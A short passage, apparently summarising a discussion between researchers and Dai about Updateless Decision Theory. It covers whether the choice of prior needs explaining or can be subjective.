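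The other researcher thought UDT's basic intuition was sound and that a newer theory of learning agents supported it. This researcher saw nothing left to explain about the choice of prior. Agents with a given prior do well in the kinds of world that prior favours, and no prior is best in every kind of world. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the prior were subjective or arbitrary.
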